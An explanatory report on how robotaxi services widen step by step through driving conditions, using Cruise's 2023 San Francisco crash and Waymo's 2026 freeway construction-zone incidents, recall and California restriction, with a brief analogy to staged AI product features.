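# Driving Conditions and AI Features as Steps in a Staged Release

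## What makes a step in a staged release clean

A staged release brings a new technology into public use gradually. A company opens a service under narrow limits, gathers evidence on how it performs, then relaxes one limit or adds one function and gathers evidence again. Robotaxi companies, which carry passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel, widen their service by driving condition. They start on city streets by day and may later add night, rain, freeways, airports and other cities. Companies that sell AI assistants widen theirs by feature, meaning a function that changes what the product can take in, keep or do. A step is one condition or feature added to a service people already use.

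Five AI features come up repeatedly below. Voice lets a user speak to a model and hear it answer. Memory carries information about the user from one conversation into later ones. Browsing lets the model search the web and read web pages. With computer use, the model operates a browser or a whole desktop by reading the screen and sending clicks and keystrokes. Code execution lets the model write and run programs, usually in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can reach.

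Going step by step keeps mistakes small and traceable. If crashes or complaints rise after a step, the company knows what it changed last and can change it back. If they don't, it has a record to show before it asks to expand. California has written a staged process into law. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' announcement *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the path for ordinary cars: testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and then applying for commercial service, with 50,000 test miles in each testing phase.

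A staged release works only to the extent that its steps are separable. Events in 2026 cast doubt on whether road conditions are, though people readily assume they are because rain and freeways look like separate things. The worry is more obvious with AI features, because one feature may store or act on what another brings in.

### How a driving permit states its conditions

Engineers call the set of conditions in which an automated driving system should work its operational design domain, or ODD. Typical dimensions are road type, speed, weather, time of day and area. California's earlier definition, in section 227.02(j) of Title 13 of the state's code of regulations, named the same dimensions. The DMV rewrote its rules in April 2026, and the definition is now at 227.02(mm) in California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. Section 227.02(j) now defines an emergency "avoidance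 area".

California's new wording closely follows ISO 34501, the International Organization for Standardization's vocabulary for testing automated driving (ISO, 2022). Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) quote the ISO definition in full in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*. Both versions define an ODD as the operating conditions under which a given system "is specifically designed to function". Their examples include environmental and time-of-day restrictions and the presence or absence of certain traffic or roadway characteristics. ISO's version also lists geography, which California has dropped from its definition, though a company still needs the DMV's approval before it deploys in a new area.

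An ODD describes the conditions a car was designed for, so a car can leave its ODD while staying on the same street if conditions there change. ASAM, an industry body that writes standards for automotive testing, states in a concept paper on ODDs that a car has left its ODD when real conditions fall outside what the designers intended.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, provides a current example of a written ODD. In January 2026, Waymo asked the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger service, to approve an updated safety plan for a larger ODD in *Advice Letter 0004* (2026). The commission's approval, issued on August 14 in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), covered a wider area and a new vehicle, the Ojai. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain*, which still quotes the older California definition in a footnote, describes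 the domain one dimension at a time.

The entry for roadway type covers every kind of road that a ride-hailing or delivery service can reach: freeways, highways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots and driveways. Waymo also includes all speed limits and all hours of the day. Under weather, it includes all rain, fog and "other conditions", except that for now the cars will not drive without a human when snow or ice is widespread on the roadway. Waymo adds that its system tends to slow down as fog thickens or rain gets heavier, which helps it respond to surrounding traffic that has also slowed.

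Unlike the other entries, the one for dynamic operating parameters describes a power that Waymo keeps for itself. The company may restrict some or all of its cars at certain times of day, around certain road features or in certain weather. If a car meets conditions outside its current parameters, the system should be capable of reaching a minimal risk condition, which California's rules define as a stable, stopped state. If a trained driver is aboard, the system also alerts the driver, who may take over and continue the trip.

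A map marks the boundary of a service area, and the same map applies with or without a driver. Waymo says it validates its technology in each new area before it removes the driver there, so permission to serve an area comes before service. Engadget's *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego* lists counties from Sonoma to San Diego and quotes the company as saying that "expansion will be gradual".

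Together, the entries exclude almost nothing. The limits on the service on a given day come mostly from the dynamic parameters, which Waymo sets and changes. A real step for riders, such as freeways opening in one city, may fall entirely within an ODD the state approved long before.

Waymo's entries also don't refer to one another. ODDs often take this form. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, gives a simple example with three statements: the car operates on motorways, there are no pedestrians, and the speed is at most 60 km/h. Each statement restricts one attribute, and all three must hold at once. If each attribute is treated as an axis, an ODD of this kind is a box.

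But an ODD can also hold conditional limits, where the acceptable value of one attribute depends on another. In an example from Skoglund and colleagues, lanes must be wider than 2.6 metres if the ODD includes trucks. The ASAM concept paper describes a car that may drive at up to 80 km/h but only up to 40 in heavy fog, and another that may use motorways only when it isn't raining. It also describes an engineer joining two ODDs, one for highways in sunshine and one for city streets in sunshine or rain. The joined ODD allows rain only on city streets, so combining the two approvals does not approve driving on highways in the rain.

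The standards allow such limits. ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) sets out the attributes for building an ODD, and its draft (ISO, 2022) already had a clause on conditional statements. In April 2025, ASAM (2025) released OpenODD 1.0.0, a machine-readable format for ODDs. Waymo's statement has no conditional limits. Because the state approved every road type, every hour and every kind of rain and fog, Waymo's cars may drive on a freeway at night in dense fog unless the company chooses to hold them back.

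### Four tests

A step is clean if the company can state it exactly, someone can enforce and withdraw it, its added risk hardly depends on which other steps are in use, and it stays the same over time. Few steps meet all four criteria perfectly, so it is more useful to compare how closely they meet them.

A step is exact if every situation falls either inside or outside it. ASAM's concept paper requires this and shows how to do it, for instance by defining heavy rain as more than 5 millimetres an hour with drops over 1 millimetre across. Skoglund and colleagues built a template that software checks. When they entered a lane with a speed limit of 31 under a ceiling of 30, the program did not produce the ODD. Waymo's snow exclusion is less exact because "widespread" has no number attached, so someone has to judge whether the snow is widespread.

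How a definition treats unlisted conditions also matters. A restrictive definition excludes them from the ODD, while a permissive one includes them. Waymo's weather entry is permissive because it includes "other conditions". The ASAM paper recommends the restrictive approach as the default, and quotes an earlier British project's warning that a permissive ODD leaves it unclear whether a car may handle something its authors never modelled. Labels for AI features can be similarly unclear. "Browsing" could mean searching an index, opening a page that the user names or following any link the model finds, and those are different things to release.

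Driving permits are strongest on enforcement. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a manufacturer must certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside the stated ODD. It needs new approval before it adds a road type, an area or a vehicle model, changes its approved days or hours, removes a listed restriction, or raises the top speed by more than 15 miles an hour. The DMV can also reverse a step by cutting the area, road types, weather, hours or fleet size, and it may do so immediately when it finds an imminent hazard. It did this on November 11, when it barred Waymo from California's freeways, as Paoletto reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). To regain permission, a company submits data on how it has fixed the problem.

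Even on roads, some limits are easier to enforce than others. A car can tell from its map that a freeway ramp is coming and decline to take it. But rain can start wherever the car is, and a company that stops operating in rain still has to get the cars already on the road to a safe stop. Similarly, a company can switch off an AI feature for every user within minutes, but it can't take back emails the model has already sent.

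Experts disagree about how permanent an ODD is. ASAM's paper calls for an ODD definition that remains valid for a vehicle's whole lifetime, while Shakeri writes that an ODD changes with every change in sensors or system design. Both views are partly right, because "freeways at night" means the same thing from year to year, but the risk of driving there depends on the software, roadworks, new junctions and the habits of other drivers. California's list of changes that need fresh approval includes a new vehicle model but not a new version of the driving software, so a safety record can describe software that the fleet no longer runs. Similarly, when an AI company replaces the model behind an unchanged button, the feature's record can describe a model that its users no longer have.

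### Measuring interaction

Whether the risk of one step depends on another is a matter of arithmetic. Let R be the rate of harm, say crashes per million trips, and let A and B be two steps. Then the interaction between them is

I(A,B) = R(A and B) − R(A) − R(B) + R(neither)

R(A) is the rate on trips with A but not B, and R(B) is the rate on trips with B but not A. On its own, A adds R(A) − R(neither) to the baseline risk, and B adds R(B) − R(neither). If A and B didn't affect each other, the rate on trips with both would be the baseline plus those two additions, or R(A) + R(B) − R(neither). The interaction is the true rate on trips with both minus that sum.

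The following rates are invented, purely to show the calculation.

| Crashes per million trips (invented) | Steps that do not interact | Steps that interact |
|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | 1 | 1 |
| A alone | 2 | 2 |
| B alone | 3 | 3 |
| A and B together | 4 | 12 |
| Interaction I(A,B) | 4 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 0 | 12 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 8 |

Suppose that A is freeways and B is heavy rain, and that the company has tried freeways only in dry weather and rain only on city streets. It knows the first three rates. Adding them up, it predicts a rate of 4 for a freeway in the rain. In the left-hand column the prediction is right, so the separate records support the combined service. In the right-hand column the three known rates and the prediction are the same, but the true rate is three times as high. More trips with A alone or B alone would not help, because they would only refine the estimates of rates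 that are identical in both columns. The two cases differ only in the fourth rate, which nobody can observe until the two steps occur together.

Speed and wetness can be expected to interact on roads because a car's braking distance grows with the square of its speed and shrinks as the tyres grip better, so the two effects multiply. If the friction coefficient is 0.7 on a dry road and 0.4 on a wet one, a car travelling at 40 km/h needs about 9 metres to stop in the dry and 16 in the wet. At 100 km/h in the dry, it needs 56. Adding the separate effects of speed and wetness gives 63 metres for 100 km/h in the wet, but the braking formula gives 98. A system that slows down in the rain, as Waymo says its own does, can shrink that gap and might close it, so the size of an interaction has to come from evidence about the particular fleet.

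That evidence builds up slowly. Suppose, with the same invented rates, that half of all trips involve neither step, 20% involve A alone, 25% involve B alone and 5% involve both. The fleet's crash rate is then 1.85 per million trips without an interaction and 2.25 with one, a difference that a company could easily attribute to chance. The difference is clearer in the trips with both steps, but there are few of them. Five million trips would include 250,000 with both steps, with one expected crash if the steps do not interact and three if they do. When the expected number is one, chance alone would produce three or more crashes about 8% of the time.

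The formula uses an additive scale, but some statisticians would ask whether the risks multiply. In the example, A doubles the baseline and B triples it, so a combined rate of 6 would be unremarkable on a multiplicative scale, although the formula gives an interaction of 2. The additive scale is more useful for deciding on a release because it counts the extra crashes that follow from allowing both steps together. The interaction can also be negative, if one step makes the other safer.

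California's mileage rules do not require the fourth rate. To widen an existing permit for ordinary cars, a manufacturer must drive at least 25,000 test miles "throughout the intended operational design domain", but the regulation sets no minimum for any one condition or pair of conditions. A regulator could require miles in the pairs that look dangerous, though the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of steps. The cautious alternative is a conditional limit, where a company allows driving on freeways and in heavy rain but not both at once. This keeps its service within the conditions that its separate records cover.

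## Cruise in San Francisco: hours, speed and weather as permit limits

Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors (GM), was the first company to charge for driverless rides in California. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) gave it a permit in June 2022, and it operated under much tighter limits than Waymo does now. Sixteen months later, one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian along a downtown street, and the limits in the permit had little bearing on what went wrong.

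### The 2022 permit

The CPUC's *Resolution TL-19137* (2022) allowed Cruise to carry paying passengers between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at no more than 30 miles an hour, on selected San Francisco streets outside the dense downtown core. The cars had to stay off active railway crossings and out of lanes with light rail, and could not operate in heavy rain or fog. The CPUC's press announcement gives a longer list of excluded weather: heavy rain, heavy fog, heavy smoke, hail, sleet and snow.

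A ride was allowed only if it met all of these limits, which gave the public some protection against dangerous combinations of conditions. A rush-hour trip downtown in heavy rain would have broken three limits, so it would have remained forbidden even if the commission had relaxed two.

Cruise's service started at night, when darkness makes driving harder but the streets are emptier. The commission described the permitted times as "lower-traffic, overnight hours", and CBS News reported that the limits kept the service to places and times with less traffic and fewer pedestrians. The hours were therefore a proxy for traffic. The time is far easier to check than the number of people on a street, but a street near bars may still be crowded at 11 p.m. on a Saturday.

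The commission did not cap the fleet. Cruise proposed to use up to 30 cars, and San Francisco, Sacramento, Oakland and Los Angeles wanted Cruise to seek new approval before adding more. The commission agreed that scale could affect safety but said its rules did not require approval for extra cars.

To change its hours, area, road types, speed range or weather limits, Cruise had to submit an updated Passenger Safety Plan and wait for the commission to approve it. The plan describes procedures, such as how passengers find the right car, get in and out safely and reach staff during the ride, but it does not have to include a crash rate. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance asked the commission to refuse the permit until there was more data on driverless cars, but the commission replied that its rules set no mileage or performance threshold. The commission's staff admitted that they could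 not yet describe the technology's net safety impact. Automated cars had covered fewer than 2 million miles in the commission's pilot passenger programmes, and Cruise accounted for less than 1% of them.

### Paid rides at all hours

In December 2022, Cruise asked to relax three limits at once so that it could charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco, at any hour and at up to 35 miles an hour. The CPUC agreed on August 10, 2023, in *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), which lists no change to the weather limits. The vote was 3–1 and followed six and a half hours of public comment, according to *California Approves Autonomous Cars Over Local Concerns* (Ionescu, 2023).

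The decision changed less on the streets than it might seem, because Cruise already had permission to give free driverless rides throughout the city at any hour, and to charge for rides throughout the city if a safety driver was aboard. The new approval let it charge for driverless rides. The earlier limits had restricted what Cruise could sell more than where and when its driverless cars could drive, even though a pedestrian faces the same risk whether or not the passenger is paying.

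The commission found the safety record encouraging. Cruise had reported five collisions under its 2022 permit, none with injuries. But that permit covered only night-time trips in part of the city, so the record offered little evidence about daytime driving downtown. In the interaction formula, it supplied the rate for "neither" daytime nor downtown, while Cruise was asking to add both at once. Free rides could have supplied some of the missing evidence, but the resolution gives no crash rates by hour or district.

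San Francisco's transport agencies and its Mayor's Office of Disability opposed the expansion. They counted 92 unplanned stops reported in 911 calls between May 29 and December 31, 2022, most of them involving Cruise cars. They also described Cruise cars blocking buses and trams, obstructing a fire department vehicle on its way to an emergency, running over a fire hose and driving into an emergency scene. The city wanted the commission to require public data on the cars' readiness before any expansion, keep the cars out of downtown and off the roads at peak hours, and let the fleet grow only in set increments.

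The commission called these incidents concerning but said "anecdotes" were not a robust enough basis for changing its findings. It left the assessment of the cars' technical ability to the DMV, which had already approved an ODD covering the whole city at all hours. In comments on the draft decision, the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA) quoted the commission's worry that its reporting rules might not reveal safety problems as they emerged.

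The city had also calculated that Cruise's injury crash rate was much higher than that of average human drivers. The commission objected that the analysis covered only about 790,000 miles and compared Cruise with a national average without adjusting for the type of road. The criticism was fair, but so few miles could not show that the cars were safe either. Commissioner John Reynolds acknowledged in the CPUC's announcement of the vote that "we do not yet have the data" to judge the cars against human drivers.

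A week after the approval, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, injuring a passenger. The DMV investigated and asked Cruise to scale back its operations in the meantime.

### The crash of October 2, 2023

The crash that ended Cruise's driverless service in California happened downtown, at 5th and Market Streets, at 9:29 p.m. Cruise (2024) later filed two reports with the commission, an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their timelines.

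The Cruise car, which had no passengers, was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. Both cars pulled away when the light turned green. A woman then entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. She took 2.6 seconds to cross the Cruise car's lane. During that time the Cruise car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles an hour, because its software predicted that she would be out of the way when it arrived. She then stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her path.

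The Nissan hit the pedestrian at 21.7 miles an hour without braking. The Cruise software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it checked them only for conflicts with the Cruise car's route. After the Nissan hit her, the software tracked her only intermittently. She fell into the Cruise car's lane about 21.5 feet ahead of it, and 0.78 seconds later the car struck her at 18.6 miles an hour. The car had sent its first braking command only a quarter of a second before it struck her. Its front left wheel ran over her, and it stopped with her underneath.

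About a twentieth of a second later, the car began to move again. Its body had hidden most of the woman from its laser sensors, so the software placed her at the side of the car and recorded a side impact. The car was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but to pull over in the outermost lane after a side impact. It was already in that lane, but a map error kept the software from recognising this.

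The car dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. Her body's resistance made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a fault, and the car stopped 8.8 seconds after first hitting her. Without that fault, it might have continued for up to 100 feet. She survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

Exponent and Koopman differ over the first impact. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided the pedestrian entirely only if it had started braking as she landed in its lane, and judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman argues that the danger was visible earlier, since the car had tracked her while she was stranded in traffic and when the vehicle beside it hit her. He adds that California law tells drivers to slow down for someone in a crosswalk, whereas the Cruise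 car accelerated. They agree about the dragging. Exponent wrote that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

### Whether any limit would have prevented it

The table compares the limits on paid driverless rides with the circumstances of the crash.

| Limit | June 2022 permit | August 2023 approval | The crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. | All hours | 9:29 p.m. |
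| Speed | Up to 30 mph | Up to 35 mph | At most 19.1 mph |
| Area | Selected streets outside the downtown core | All of San Francisco | Downtown |
| Weather | No heavy rain, fog or smoke; no hail, sleet or snow | No change listed | Not named as a factor |

The 2022 limits on hours and area would each have ruled out a paid ride at that place and time. But Cruise could still have sent the car there to give free rides, and nothing in the sequence of events depended on the time. The same crash half an hour later would have fallen within the original hours. The speed cap was irrelevant, because the car never came near it and the dragging happened at less than 8 miles an hour. Koopman notes that it was dark with some street lighting, but the investigators did not name environmental conditions as a cause.

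A rule about what the car does after a collision could have prevented the dragging. Koopman recommends that the car wait briefly for remote assistance before moving again. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over by then. A safety driver in the car could also have intervened. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles for a software change that would have kept the car stationary. None of these measures is a driving condition, so a regulator could have tightened every such limit in the permit without requiring any of them.

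The car pulled over to try to reach a minimal risk condition, the same fallback cars use when they leave their ODD. The protection a permit limit offers therefore depends partly on how well that fallback works. Koopman suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to design cars that cleared the road quickly. If so, an effort to reduce the unplanned stops the city complained about made this crash worse.

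The limits on hours and speed do best on two of the four tests for a clean step, exactness and enforcement. Software can check the time and the car's speed continuously, and a company can restore an old limit by changing a setting. The weather limit does less well because the 2022 resolution gives no threshold for "heavy" rain.

Hours do worse on interaction because the effect of changing them depends on the district. Moving from night to day brings better light but also more traffic. Traffic on a quiet residential street may change little between midnight and noon, while a downtown junction fills with pedestrians, buses and delivery vans. Because the commission extended the hours and the area together, a later rise in crashes would have been hard to trace to either change.

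Limiting driving to set hours only partly fixes the conditions, because light and traffic between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. vary with the season and the day of the week. The crash happened more than two and a half hours after sunset but before the original permit hours began, so a limit based on darkness would have classed the trip as a night drive even though the original hours did not.

### Disclosure, suspension and GM's exit

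The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023, for two reasons. The car's behaviour raised concern that Cruise's vehicles could not respond safely to incidents involving a pedestrian, and Cruise had failed to tell the department about the pullover at a meeting the day after the crash.

By that morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the woman, according to the investigation Cruise published. Staff played, or tried to play, a full video for the DMV and federal regulators, but connection problems probably interrupted it and nobody mentioned the dragging. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise's first two written reports to the federal regulator also omitted it, and the company gave journalists a shorter clip that didn't show it.

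Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead them. The firm had been working for both Cruise and GM, and Smith (2024) notes that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions. The firm did not interview the regulators, so its account of the meetings comes mainly from Cruise's documents and employees.

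Koopman considers the poor disclosure arguably the main reason Cruise had to shut down its operations. It damaged trust in the company, but the DMV's safety finding did not depend on it. Even if Cruise had been more open, its cars could still have driven off with a person underneath. Returning Cruise to its 2022 hours would not have fixed that. The DMV instead stopped all of Cruise's driverless operations in the state, but allowed tests with safety drivers to continue.

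Cruise then paused driverless service in every city. Its chief executive resigned, and in December 2023 it cut 24% of its workforce. In December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business and concentrate on driver assistance for personal cars. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

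## Waymo on freeways and at airports

Waymo's trouble in 2026 centred on one driving condition, freeways, whereas Cruise's worst crash had little to do with the conditions in its permit. The industry had expected freeways to be easy because they have "no jaywalkers, no unprotected left turns", as Andrew Hawkins of The Verge writes in a passage quoted in Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026). California barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways a year after the company began offering freeway rides to the public.

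### From staff rides to the May pause

Waymo first gave freeway rides to employees and their guests for more than a year, according to KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport*. The article quotes co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov calling driverless freeway travel "easy to conceive, yet hard to truly master". Waymo launched the rides publicly in November 2025. Its *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025) announced them for a growing number of customers in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles, and cited millions of freeway miles with employees and guests.

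On the same day that Waymo introduced freeway trips in the Bay Area, it extended its service there down the Peninsula to San José and began serving San José's airport. Cruise's 2023 expansion had combined steps in a similar way. Combining steps can make the cause of later problems hard to trace, but Waymo's problems were easy to trace because they happened at freeway roadworks.

The fullest account of Waymo cars entering freeway construction zones is *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. In Phoenix, one car on April 11 and five on April 19 drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars and staff dealt with closures. Then, on May 18, seven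 cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off the adjacent lane and entered freeway lanes where construction was under way.

The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again, and this time the public noticed. SFist (2026), a San Francisco news site, reported that Waymo had stopped using freeways in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. It also described videos from a passenger, Elliot Slade, who wrote that his car "blasted through cones" and sped away from the police. SFist reported that one video showed a remote operator had taken over before the episode began. The recall report attributes the May entries to the driving software and does not mention a remote operator's involvement.

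Waymo responded that its cars safely navigate construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. The figure does not separate freeways from city streets, so a fleet that drives mostly on city streets could reach it while encountering few freeway closures.

### The recall and the return

On June 8, Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 driving systems, all capable of driving on freeways without a human. According to the report, the software put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or did both.

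The first version of NHTSA's recall report, dated June 17, only outlined the remedy, but the amended version of July 2 is more specific. New software recognises freeway construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that the car may be in one. Waymo also changed its procedures so that staff could identify planned closures earlier and give more remote help to a car that had entered one. It began resuming freeway driving on June 25 and finished updating the fleet by June 29.

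Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reports that public freeway rides returned on July 29, starting in Phoenix, for customers who had asked for access in the app. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, Waymo said it was resuming freeways across its whole service area, "including areas with construction". The return was therefore broader than one limited to stretches without roadworks. However, Waymo told customers that it might route cars off the freeway for reasons known ahead of time. Engadget suggests these could include construction, but Waymo would make that decision for each trip.

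### The November restriction

Two incidents in early November ended the second period of public freeway rides. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates them to November 5 and 6, but KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on November 17, places both in the previous week, which began on November 9. In the first, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

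The second took place on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, where the California Highway Patrol was running a traffic break. In a traffic break, police cars weave across the lanes to slow everyone behind them, usually because of a crash or an object on the road ahead. *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280* (Barmann, 2026) describes a video in which two patrol cars were slowing the traffic when a Waymo tried to pass them in the fast lane. An officer swerved, and the Waymo tried to get around the patrol car. Barmann asks whether the software recognises police only when their lights are flashing.

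On November 11, the DMV restricted Waymo's deployment and driverless testing permits, a decision it announced on November 17. The department found an "imminent hazard to public safety", mainly because Waymo's cars had kept entering construction zones while workers and equipment were there, despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents. A DMV spokesman told KQED that the traffic break had contributed to the order.

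The DMV has no authority outside California, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other freeway markets, which Potter lists as Phoenix, Miami and Austin. News reports call this the second halt of the year. If the April measures in the recall report count, it was the third restriction on Waymo's freeway driving in 2026, though the report does not give their extent. Planetizen's November 30 article still described Waymo's cars as off the freeways.

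Waymo replied that the California incidents involved no injuries or collisions, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026). The company also told reporters that its street service was still providing more than half a million trips a week. Potter quotes it calling the episodes "largely isolated incidents".

"Isolated" understates 16 cars entering closures in seven months, although the entries fell on only four dates: one car on April 11, five on April 19, seven on May 18 and three on November 5. Such clusters are to be expected in a fleet that shares its software, because several cars that reach the same closure can make the same mistake. The entries therefore provide less information about how often the software fails than 16 unrelated errors would. But they also mean that one misread closure can send several cars towards the same road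 crew.

Almost a hundred days passed between the return of public rides in Phoenix and the entries on Route 101. Before the May pause, entries had occurred on three dates within six weeks. The longer gap may mean that the new software helped, or that Waymo made fewer freeway trips, since it brought customers back gradually. Counting the freeway trips that met roadworks before and after the recall would help distinguish these explanations.

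Waymo's general safety record is much stronger. In a post of September 24, 2026, Waymo reported on more than 270 million driverless miles in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco up to the end of June. It calculated that its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. The post gives no separate figure for freeways, and its data end four months before the incidents on Route 101 and Interstate 280. Most of what worried the DMV would also not show up in crash counts, because a car that drives through a work zone without hitting anyone doesn't raise the crash rate and may even lower it slightly by adding miles.

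### What a freeway adds to a construction zone

Construction zones are common on city streets, where Waymo's cars had encountered them for years. The company also had millions of freeway miles before the public launch. In terms of the interaction formula, it had plenty of evidence about A (freeways) and B (construction zones) separately, but the cars failed in freeway construction zones.

The size of the interaction is unknown because the recall report gives the number of entries but no rates. The report describes the defect as occurring in freeway construction zones, and Waymo recalled only the systems that could drive on freeways on their own. This suggests a problem specific to the combination of freeways and construction zones. Cars that never use freeways can't show a freeway fault, so their exclusion from the recall doesn't show that they handle construction on other streets well.

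Speed is the best-supported part of the explanation. The recall report states that driving at speed in a freeway construction zone makes collisions more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that the software needs three seconds to detect that a lane is closed. The car covers about 34 metres in that time at 25 miles an hour, and 87 at 65. Braking on a dry road, with the friction coefficient of 0.7 used earlier, takes another 9 metres at the lower speed and 62 at the higher. The total distance is 43 metres on the street and 149 on the freeway.

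The layout of a closure matters too. According to Waymo's report, the cars in Phoenix passed ramp closure signs and the cars in the Bay Area drove between cones, but the report does not explain why those layouts were difficult. One likely reason is that freeway cones stand further apart. The federal manual for traffic signs and roadworks suggests that the distance in feet between cones along a closed lane should be at most twice the speed limit in miles an hour, though states can set tighter limits. That allows 130 feet between cones at 65 miles an hour and 50 feet at 25. Within a 300-foot view of the road, the software might have to infer a closed lane from two or three cones on a freeway, compared with six on a city street.

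Another inference from the road's design is that missing a closure sign has larger consequences at a ramp than on an ordinary street. A driver who turns into a closed street can often turn around or take the next side street, but one who misses a ramp closure sign has joined a road with barriers on both sides and may have to travel a long way to the next exit.

The recall report doesn't discuss where the car should stop, so the rest of this paragraph is inference. On a city street, a car usually reaches a minimal risk condition by pulling over to the kerb or, at worst, blocking a slow lane. On a freeway, a car that stops in a live lane risks being hit from behind. The shoulder might be better, but roadworks often take it up. If the car has already entered the closure, stopping may leave it in the path of construction trucks, while driving on takes it past more workers.

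Another recall that Waymo filed in May, over flooded roads, gives this reading some indirect support. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on faster roads the car might slow for a flooded lane but not stop. Both recalls are consistent with software that tended not to stop in fast traffic. The freeway report mentions "other freeway hazards" that the software ranked too highly. It does not name them, but a collision from behind could be one.

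The traffic break on Interstate 280 is a different kind of problem, better understood as part of the freeway step itself. Police direct traffic on city streets too, but there they typically stand at a junction or park a car across the road. A rolling block by patrol cars makes sense mainly on a fast road with several lanes in the same direction, so even extensive city driving would have given Waymo's cars little practice with it. Calculating an interaction between freeways and traffic breaks would also require the rate of harm in traffic breaks away from freeways, and hardly any breaks happen there.

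The summer's recall may not have prepared the cars for the Interstate 280 incident either. According to the report, the new software improved the response to emergency vehicles only when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone, and accounts of the incident do not mention one.

### Airports and their dependence on freeways

An airport seems like a better-defined step than a freeway because it has a clear boundary and an operator that can decide when to let cars in and where they may stop. San Francisco International Airport (SFO) and Waymo agreed on three phases. Trained specialists sat behind the wheel in the first, Waymo's cars carried employees without a driver in the second, and the third opened rides to the public, starting in January 2026.

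The phases at SFO mostly control who is inside the car. This limits how many passengers are exposed to early mistakes and lets the airport see how the cars handle its roads. The largest change for people outside the car comes between the first and second phases, when the cars start driving without the specialist.

Waymo opened its later services to customers in stages. *From the road* (2026) reports that Waymo served riders in San Antonio for part of the year before opening the app to everyone on October 14, including for trips to the airport. A week later, Waymo opened Harry Reid International Airport in Las Vegas to existing riders and planned to admit others gradually. The Las Vegas airport has set aside zones for autonomous vehicles at two terminals, so the cars have a known place to stop, which they rarely have at a freeway closure.

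| Airport | How access opened | Public freeway rides in the area before November 11, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| San José | November 2025, on the same day as Bay Area freeways | Yes |
| San Francisco | Specialists, then employees, then the public from January 2026 | Yes |
| San Antonio | Everyone from October 14, 2026, after a period of narrower access to the service | No |
| Las Vegas | Existing riders from October 21, 2026, with others to follow | No |

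The last column of the table shows why the November halt affected these airports so differently. Las Vegas and San Antonio had no public freeway rides to lose, so a Las Vegas rider can still travel between the airport and anywhere in the current 24-square-mile service area.

SFO is about 13 miles from downtown San Francisco, and the usual routes are Route 101 and Interstate 280. Barmann writes that the November restriction made Waymo unavailable for SFO trips for the second time since January. SFist was more careful in May, when it told readers they could not take a Waymo to SFO "at least not via any freeway". The two accounts leave some doubt about whether a trip by surface streets remained possible. Such a trip would be much slower, since ten miles take 10 minutes at 60 miles an hour and 30 minutes at 20, and a traveller with a flight to catch may well choose another taxi.

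So airport access can lose much of its value even if the airport's permission doesn't change. Nobody had found a fault in how Waymo's cars behaved at SFO's pickup area, but the service became less useful because the trip there relied on a step that the DMV had withdrawn. The interaction formula measures harm, so it would not count this loss of usefulness.

Airport service doesn't depend entirely on freeways. Waymo served Phoenix's Sky Harbor, its first major airport, before the public could ride on freeways. Freeways later made the trip there faster, and Waymo used that trip as an example when it launched freeway rides. Robotaxis can serve an airport near the centre of a service area without freeways, but service to a distant one may barely function without them.

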